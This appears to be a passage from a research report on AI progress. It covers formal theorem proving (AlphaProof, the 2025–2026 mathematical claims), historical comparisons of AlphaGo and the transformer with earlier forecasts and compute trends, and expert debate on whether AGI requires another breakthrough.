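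The training loop resembled AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement. Whenever Lean accepted one, training made the language model more likely to propose the steps in it. The improved model then guided searches on harder problems. Lean checks every step, so unlike R1-Zero, AlphaProof could not earn a reward for a solution whose mistakes cancelled out.

When a problem was still too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it and ran the same loop on those. Some variants were easy enough to earn rewards, and training on them adapted the network to that problem. Jason Rute suggested in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) that when a developer is prepared to spend days on one theorem, reinforcement learning also lets many separate searches share what they find. He knew of only one earlier paper that had used reinforcement learning to prove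 a single theorem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. These included Problem 6, the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Two former IMO gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions.

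AlphaGeometry 2 worked differently from AlphaProof. Its language model suggested extra points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine worked out what followed from them. It solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together, the two systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, so the systems earned a silver-medal score but did not meet the contest's time limit.

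People also translated the six problems into formal language by hand. The translation had to be accurate because AlphaProof takes the formal statement as given, and a proof of the wrong statement would score no points in the contest.

The formal game also leaves out finding the answer, which is part of what a contestant does. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) pointed out that AlphaProof's Lean proof shows that this answer is right without indicating how anyone would guess it. DeepMind used additional, informal systems to propose answers, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove.

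### Ordinary language, 2025

A year later, two general language models reached gold-medal standard without Lean. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* (2025) reports that the model kept to the contest's time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think got the same score, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), its result was officially certified, unlike OpenAI's.

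These results surprised experts. That June, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had said that nobody could hire enough people to mark the long proofs such training would need. OpenAI says its model was general-purpose and used new reinforcement learning methods and a lot of test-time compute, but it has not explained how it rewarded proofs.

Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, explains in Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) that AlphaProof has to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, while Deep Think can cite it because it writes in ordinary language. He expects AlphaProof to speed up as the library grows. The disadvantage of using ordinary language is that no program rejects a bad proof. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers told Scientific American that this was progress because earlier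 models tended to make up an answer.

The 2025 results show that formal search is unnecessary for problems of this difficulty. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't help, because the problems differed from those of 2024 and the language models were a year newer. Formal systems also improved. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records that Harmonic's Aristotle system reached gold standard in 2025 using Lean, and that ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver.

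### AlphaEvolve and search over programs

DeepMind applied a looser form of search to problems where the answer is an object rather than a proof, such as an arrangement of points or a fast algorithm. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model writes programs that produce candidate answers, and another program scores the answers. AlphaEvolve repeatedly keeps the best programs and has the model modify them. Like AlphaGo, it combines a network's suggestions with an exact score, but it searches by modifying and selecting programs instead of exploring a tree of moves. This process improves the programs and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

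Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most of them and improved on it in some. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that the main limit is that AlphaEvolve outputs a program or a construction, not a checked proof. A new arrangement of points can show that a certain score is possible, but not that it is the best possible.

AlphaProof Nexus (2026) combined the two approaches. It keeps a population of incomplete Lean proofs, in which the word "sorry" marks each gap. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how Gemini models edit these proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill a particular gap by tree search. Tree search is now one of several tools available to a general language model that plans the proof. AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of 353 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

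### The mathematical claims of 2026

General models soon moved on to open problems, and mathematicians used Lean to check the results. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle translated them into Lean. The proofs were correct, but Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important, and one of the problems turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

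In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result, but people who study the paper are not studying the argument that Lean checked.

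On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The three withdrawn papers had none, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The remaining manuscripts range from machine-checked theorems to arguments that specialists have yet to read. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

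One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of his zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The hypothesis implies the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. OpenAI's manuscript claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

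On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with Claude. A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the result.

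Several checks support that confidence. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard had warned that a Lean proof may prove something other than what its author intends. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof, so it is unlikely that a bug in Lean let a mistake through. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

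Maynard says that no human fully understands the proof yet, and Alpöge says that he released it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "completely outrageous". Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed several independent checks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

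Other claims have weaker support. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released Lean proofs that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements match the original conjecture. In October OpenAI had announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, so nobody else could assess the claim.

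### How the models found the proofs

The companies' accounts suggest that the models usually found an argument first and formalised it afterwards. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers for years?* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to develop, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking. In May, OpenAI's model solved an Erdős problem about distances between points. The company said it had not designed the model to search through proof strategies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Two years earlier, AlphaProof had needed to search through Lean steps to solve school-level problems, so stronger language models appear to have replaced much of that search.

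People still contributed ideas to the two most famous results. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had devised the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof. In a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose a simple setting in which two ideas could be combined and guided Claude to the right analogue of it. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. By contrast, OpenAI says that most results in the October release came from one fixed procedure.

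Lean could still have played a large role in training, where every accepted proof could serve as a verifiable reward. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October manuscripts or published the prompts, and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much these models learned from a formal checker before they attempted the problems.

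## What the cases share, and how far they were foreseen

AlphaProof combined two breakthroughs that had become important in opposite ways. AlphaGo was a public triumph in one narrow task, and Hassabis says over 200 million people watched its match against Lee Sedol. The transformer looked like a modest improvement in machine translation, and its generality appeared only when developers built far larger versions.

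| | AlphaGo (2016) | Transformer (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (2024–25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What already existed | Tree search, convolutional networks, policy gradients | Attention, residual connections, the encoder and decoder | The transformer, next-token pretraining | Pretrained models, policy gradients, chain of thought |
| What was new | A value network good enough for Go, combined with a policy network and search | Doing without recurrence | Scale, and the in-context learning that came with it | Long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers |
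| Training compute | About a month on 50 GPUs, for the version that beat Fan Hui | 3.5 days on 8 GPUs | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | For R1-Zero, 101,000 GPU-hours after 2.7 million of pretraining |
| Visible at once? | Yes, worldwide | Only to specialists | To researchers, and to the public after ChatGPT | Yes |
| Generality of the method | Board games, then Atari and formal proof | Text, images, proteins | Most tasks that fit into text | Mainly mathematics and programming |
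| Feedback required | Exact result of a game | Human translations, later plain text | Plain text | Automatic check of the answer |
| Who exploited it | DeepMind, then open-source Go programs | OpenAI at scale, then nearly every developer | OpenAI, then its rivals | OpenAI, DeepSeek and soon most large developers |

Most parts of each breakthrough were already in the literature. Transformers apply to more tasks than AlphaGo's method, in large part because of the feedback each learns from. AlphaGo's method needs a program that can score the outcome exactly, and few tasks have one. A transformer that learns to predict text needs only text, which covers a wide range of subjects.

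Just before the Lee match, Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo and DQN were general approaches for building narrow systems, and that a general approach for building general systems had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". GPT-3 was arguably that moment, because a single set of weights could attempt translation, arithmetic and many other tasks.

### From idea to effect

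| Starting point | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaProof's Olympiad result, July 2024 | 8 years 4 months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | OpenAI announces o1, September 2024 | 8 years 6 months |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | First GPT, June 2018 | 1 year |
| Transformer paper, June 2017 | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | 2 years 11 months |
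| Transformer paper, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |

The long gap between AlphaGo and o1 is poor evidence about how quickly researchers adopt a good idea. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes gets the right answer, and no language model of 2016 could do that on competition mathematics. Researchers first had to invent the transformer and scale it up, which took much of that time. It's also unclear how much AlphaGo influenced o1, so the gap may only be the time between two successes of a similar approach.

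Compute explains part of the delay between the transformer and GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took over 13,000 times as many operations as training the big translation model. The largest training runs have recently grown fourfold a year, which would give only a 64-fold increase in three years. But translation models were small by the standards of 2017. OpenAI's analysis *AI and Compute* (2018) put the training of AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about half of what GPT-3 used three years later. Most of those operations went into playing games, which thousands of chips can do independently, and training one large network across many chips is harder. Even so, Google was already willing to use that much computation on Go, while nobody yet had good evidence that it was worth using on predicting text.

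OpenAI needed no new architecture in the remaining two and a half years, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. It trained its models on human preferences, using a method from 2017, and then released one on a free website.

### Forecasts for Go

AlphaGo is often said to have arrived ten years early. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), which announced the program's win over Fan Hui, reported that experts had expected it to take at least another decade for a computer to beat an elite professional. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* reported that Hassabis said at the time that the program was five to ten years ahead of expectations. It also surprised DeepMind, and Le Roux's *Game over?* (2016) quotes Hassabis calling it "stronger than perhaps we were expecting".

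One well-known source for the ten-year figure is Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and co-invented Monte Carlo tree search. He told Wired in 2014 that a program might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Others who knew the field expected a win sooner.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
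| Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | 2007 | By 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of the Go program Aya | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a form of poker | 2015 | By 2020 |

Yamashita made his forecast by extrapolating the trend in the strength of Go programs, and Brundage counts it as one year off. Bowling gave his answer when Brundage asked him at a conference. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group at the University of Alberta developed the Go program Fuego, also thought it plausible that a program would soon beat the best players. In *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article he wrote with two colleagues, he said that ten years earlier he had not expected this to happen in his lifetime.

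Some of these forecasts were right about the date but wrong about the method. In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) expected the kind of intensive search that had worked for Deep Blue to work for Go. Schaeffer and his colleagues thought random playouts with "a dash of knowledge" would be enough, and celebrated the idea of a program that knew almost nothing about Go. AlphaGo's networks learned a great deal about Go, so these forecasts got the date right partly by luck.

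Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Schaeffer and David Fotland, another veteran Go programmer, expected Lee to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Brundage, by contrast, gave AlphaGo a very good chance. He took DeepMind's data on how AlphaGo's rating rose with the number of GPUs and extended the curve to about five minutes of thinking per move. That gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvement in the program. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739.

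Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and he thought the claims that AlphaGo came ten years earlier than expected rested on selected quotations. The forecasts in the table are also a selection, and people tend to remember the ones that came true. They do show that experts disagreed widely. A simple extrapolation did better than Coulom's intuition, although Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone.

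### How much of AlphaGo's jump came from hardware

Brundage argued that comparisons of AlphaGo with earlier programs should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, and Facebook's Go project had one or two. Neural networks were also improving other programs. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Some of AlphaGo's lead therefore came from a large company taking on a problem where small teams were already making progress.

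AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures such jumps by dividing an advance by the earlier yearly rate of progress and subtracting the years that actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The advance is worth 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump, or discontinuity, is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to 38 trends, mostly chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. The group's *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump that large in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The most notable was four years, in 2008.

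Go is not among the finished case studies. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, which includes Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. DeepMind's ratings allow a rough check, with GnuGo at 431 and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone at 1,929. If GnuGo represents the level of programs in 2006, just before Monte Carlo tree search, they gained about 166 points a year through 2015.

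| AlphaGo version | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 5.8 |
| 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 7.3 |

On this estimate, even the largest version falls short of the ten-year threshold. But the trend is based on only two programs. The version of GnuGo that DeepMind tested dates from 2009, and counting from that year would cut the last figure to about five years. Schaeffer and his colleagues reported that progress had slowed before 2014, and a slower trend would make the jump larger. It is fair to say the jump came several years early, but probably not a decade early.

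Brundage thought the single-GPU version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen. "Slightly" understates its lead over Crazy Stone, since a 252-point lead means winning about 81% of games. But he was right that much of AlphaGo's lead appeared only with more hardware.

Hardware does not explain all of that extra strength, however. Crazy Stone did not use GPUs, so eight of them would not have helped it. Without its two networks, AlphaGo rated only 1,457 on the same eight-GPU machine. The networks made the extra chips useful, much as the transformer made better use of extra compute than the LSTM did. In both cases, comparing the methods on old hardware understates the new one, while the results on new hardware also reflect the extra spending.

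In March 2016 Brundage could not tell how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. He wrote that success through self-play alone should raise people's opinion of the method, and AlphaGo Zero succeeded that way 19 months later. His caution about the Fan Hui result was reasonable, but the method proved more powerful than that result could show.

A jump also looks larger or smaller depending on where the measurement starts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took over 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, which it dates to 2017. Brundage noted that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and suggested that human ability might occupy a fairly narrow band. Both can be true, because programs spent most of those 30 years below strong amateur level, then went from there to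 the level of the best professionals in about five years.

### Why the transformer's importance was harder to see

The transformer's developers had no goal as clear as AlphaGo's, which was to beat a champion. The usual measure was the BLEU score for translation. Compared with other single systems on the same English–German test set, the transformer's result looked like the next step in a fast-moving field.

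| Date | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Stanford's LSTM system with attention | 20.9 |
| September 2016 | Google's LSTM system | 24.6 |
| January 2017 | Google's LSTM system with mixture-of-experts layers | 26.0 |
| June 2017 | Big transformer | 28.4 |
| June 2018 | Facebook's version of the big transformer | 29.3 |

Scores rose by 5.1 points in the 17 months to January 2017, or 0.3 points a month. At that rate, the best system in June would have scored 27.5. The transformer scored 0.9 points more, which made it about three months early by AI Impacts' method. If the trend instead ends with Facebook's convolutional system of May 2017, which scored 25.2, the transformer was about 15 months early. Both figures are far smaller than AlphaGo's.

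A breakthrough can therefore have a large effect on the field without a large jump on the usual measure. AI Impacts found the same with AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom when it won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its error rate was not more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend was based on only two years of results. In translation, BLEU also didn't measure the transformer's most important advantages, which were how quickly it trained and how well it would use more compute.

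Specialists did take notice. Steven Levy's 2024 Wired history of the paper reports that, before the conference, one review was positive, one was extremely positive and one amounted to "This is OK". The organisers put the paper in an evening poster session, where it drew a crowd that stayed until closing time. Sepp Hochreiter, the co-inventor of the LSTM, came over to praise it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that the day after the paper came out he had seen that transformers solved the LSTM's difficulty with long-range connections.

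Levy also reports that Ashish Vaswani, the paper's first author, told a colleague during the project that their work would go far beyond translation. People can embellish such recollections after a success, but papers from the time support this one. In the same month as the transformer paper, several of the same researchers published *One Model To Learn Them All*, which described a single network trained on images, speech and translation together. In January 2018 another Google team, including two of the transformer's inventors, used only the decoder to write Wikipedia articles from source documents. OpenAI's first GPT, which also used only the decoder, appeared five months later.

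The inventors therefore expected their design to be widely useful. But neither they nor anyone else is known to have predicted in 2017 that a much larger transformer would pick up new tasks from examples in its input. Brundage had asked a closely related question the year before, whether anyone should be surprised by a highly competent language assistant trained on Google's massive datasets and released by Google, and found it difficult to answer. Kaplan's scaling laws of early 2020 did not settle the question either, because they predicted only a model's loss.

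### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, offered a general explanation for such successes in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods that rely on search or learning overtake these programs as computation gets cheaper. He called the lesson bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

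AlphaGo's successors fit the pattern well. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which used a hand-tuned scoring formula. The Vision Transformer also fits because it dropped most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks.

Genewein and colleagues accept that scaling matters but object to a simple reading of the lesson. They argue that giving a brute-force search more compute fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess. Breakthroughs come from making the search more efficient, for example with better initial assumptions or a value function that saves the program from playing every line to the end.

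Brute force scales badly in Go. A program that examines every line of play needs about 250 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a program with a fixed budget gains that move after nearly 14 years. Perfect pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, reduces the factor to about 16 and the wait to about seven years. AlphaZero searched more selectively, and in chess it examined far fewer positions than Stockfish.

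This corrects a slogan more than it refutes Sutton, who gave learning as much weight as search. AlphaZero was efficient because its network had learned which moves to examine, and that learning used enormous amounts of computation. Sutton argues against people supplying the knowledge of Go, but not against their designing a better way for the program to learn.

But those designs matter a great deal, and the essay gives little help in choosing among them in advance. The LSTM was also a general method that learned from data, and researchers could have kept giving it more compute, but Gundlach estimates that it would have fallen further behind the transformer with every increase. DeepSeek found that tree search, one of Sutton's two favoured methods, did not scale well for reasoning in ordinary language.

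Language models are also an awkward case because they learn from text that people wrote. They use huge amounts of computation, but they also absorb more human knowledge than any programmer could add by hand. Sutton made this point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. The record so far is mixed, because human games turned out to be unnecessary for Go but R1-Zero still depended on human text.

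### Publication and who benefited

Google published the transformer in full and released the code. It patented the design in 2019, but rivals still built transformers. One of them, OpenAI, already had a reason to train language models on large amounts of text. In April 2017 its researchers had trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of the network's units tracked whether a review was favourable. The transformer gave them a better network for this work.

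Google had the same opportunity. It announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, in January 2020 but did not release it to the public. ChatGPT came out almost three years later and made OpenAI the best-known company in the field. By then most of the transformer's eight inventors had left Google, and the last followed in 2023. Several founded AI companies, and Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI, where he worked on o1.

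DeepMind described AlphaGo's methods in *Nature* but never released the program, and others rebuilt it from the papers. Tencent's Fine Art was beating strong professionals by 2017, and volunteers produced the open-source program Leela Zero. Shin, Kim and Kim studied professional games and found that human play began to improve markedly about 18 months after AlphaGo's win, around when Leela Zero became available. Players seem to have learned more from trying out moves on a program at home than from studying AlphaGo's published games.

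Leading laboratories have since become more secretive. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, citing possible misuse, and offered GPT-3 only through a paid service, though the GPT-3 paper detailed the model's size and training data. The GPT-4 report of 2023 disclosed neither the model's size nor its training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. DeepMind has also taken longer to publish its methods. It published the full AlphaGo paper less than four months after the match against Fan Hui, when it announced the win. AlphaProof's method appeared 16 months after its Olympiad result.

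Secrecy has not always kept rivals away for long. OpenAI published no algorithm for o1, yet four months later DeepSeek released a model with similar scores and a full account of its training. DeepSeek could build on GRPO, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. But every competitor could also see from o1's charts that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth paying for, information that had been missing for the transformer in 2017.

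## Whether general AI needs another breakthrough of this size

On 4 December 2025 Hassabis said that to reach general AI, developers would at least have to keep scaling up language models. He guessed that they would also need one or two more advances at "Transformer level or AlphaGo level", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

Demis Hassabis has since become less sure that general AI needs another breakthrough. At Davos in January, he said that scaling existing ideas might be enough but that, if pushed, he would bet against it (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). By late April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds at "about 50-50" that existing techniques would be enough with incremental improvements. Otherwise, he thought one or two big ideas were missing, and he doubted that there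 were more. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. This forecast is compatible with his 50-50 estimate, because he may expect any missing ideas to come soon.

Hassabis also defines AGI more strictly than this report does. His definition requires physical skills and all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the ability to devise a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. A system could match a typical person on a very broad range of tasks and still fall far short of that. His 50-50 estimate therefore doesn't apply to this report's lower threshold, which should be less likely to require a breakthrough.

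### What people borrow from the past cases

"Transformer level" and "AlphaGo level" describe rather different events, since AlphaGo's jump was obvious at once and the transformer's generality emerged later. People who cite these precedents usually have one property in mind.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, measures a breakthrough by the size of its gain. In March 2026 he bet that researchers would find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that AGI needs such an architecture, and contrasts it with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that there is such an architecture to find. A company that thought it could reach AGI without one would still want it, because it would save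 a lot of money. The bet is also vague, because the transformer's gain over the LSTM depends on the amount of compute. The gain was about tenfold at the compute of 2017 and, if Gundlach's extrapolation is right, several hundredfold at the compute of 2023.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes the remark. He pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two GPUs and that the transformer's inventors used at most 64, so the decisive ideas did not need the largest computers of their day. He thinks today's models don't generalise well enough. In his example, a model can practise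 every known kind of programming contest and still have worse judgement than a student who practised for a hundred hours. He has not said publicly how to fix this.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human text is running out as a source of improvement and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, as AlphaGo Zero did.

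Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus go further and think that language models are the wrong base. Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ...", and Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) shows that he still thought so in September. He wants systems built around a world model. Chollet, who created the ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles, co-founded a company that uses neural networks to guide a search for short programs, much as AlphaGo's networks guided its search for moves. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Hassabis disagrees that language models are a dead end and is sure that they will be a key component of AGI. But he also counts AlphaGo as a hybrid of the kind Marcus favours, so he and Marcus disagree less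 about what might be added to language models than about how much of the present design will remain.

Jerry Tworek's opinion carries some weight because he led OpenAI's work on reasoning models. In August 2026, after leaving the company, he said that reinforcement learning had not brought general AI. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, also quotes a "Jerry", presumably Tworek, as saying he is "pretty sure" the transformer isn't the last architecture.

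Nearly everyone named here has money at stake. LeCun, Chollet, Sutskever, Silver and Tworek have started companies to pursue something other than plain scaling, and the people who defend scaling run companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars on it.

### The case that present methods are enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the most prominent person who expects present methods to suffice. In late 2024 he said that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would expect to reach general AI by 2026 or 2027. He explained his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with Patel. Since 2017 he has held that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients: compute, the amount and quality of data, training time, and an objective on which performance keeps improving as the other three increase. Next-token prediction was one such objective,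 and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is another. He said that reinforcement learning now shows the same steady improvement with more training that next-token prediction did.

Amodei draws an analogy with GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks without special training. He expects reinforcement learning to progress similarly, from narrow skills in mathematics and programming to broad ones, as developers train on more kinds of task. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for GPT-3's generality. When DeepSeek trained R1, verifiable rewards greatly improved its performance in mathematics but barely changed its score for general helpfulness.

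His more recent statements emphasize AI systems that help build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, says much the same about Gemini in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, and credits this process with the recent leap in the company's models. If both are right, present methods may be enough indirectly, because AI systems built with them could find the missing breakthrough. In March, Altman advised using AI to help look for the new architecture.

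The claim that "present methods" are enough is hard to test because the methods keep changing. Cook points out that some people already felt around the time of GPT-4 that something more was needed, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. A 2023 prediction that scaling would suffice could be judged right or wrong depending on what counts as scaling. OpenAI's o1 was still a transformer pretrained on text, but its large improvement in mathematics came from a kind of training that hardly anyone had applied at that scale. The prediction was wrong if o1 counts as a breakthrough, but if o1 counts as more scaling, the next addition may too, and then no new method could prove the prediction wrong.

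### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues offer a way to draw this line. They describe the present paradigm as a large transformer that learns to predict human data, goes through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then has its weights frozen. In use, it relies on long chains of thought, retrieved documents and software tools. The later training stages have begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more, though in DeepSeek-R1 they used far less.

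An evolution, in their terms, adds something to this recipe that a large research community is already pursuing with the biggest models, such as continual learning, near-unlimited context or training for decisions in interactive environments. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising the network. They also mention analogue computing, chips that imitate the spikes of biological neurons, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. Such shifts are hard to predict, and they think one is most likely to come after researchers reach the limits of the current paradigm. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) still lists paradigm shifts as one of four paths beyond AGI.

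The report also claims "relatively broad consensus" that the present paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI. It cites no survey, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, and reported in March 2025 that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of them answered before reasoning models had demonstrated much. Amodei's dissent also deserves more weight than a single survey response, because few people have seen as many large training runs.

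Even if the consensus is real, it does not include the claim that AGI needs a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. Genewein and colleagues say that some evolutions will be necessary, but not that a shift will be. A person can believe that today's frozen models will never be AGI and also that reaching it will take only several years of well-funded work on known problems.

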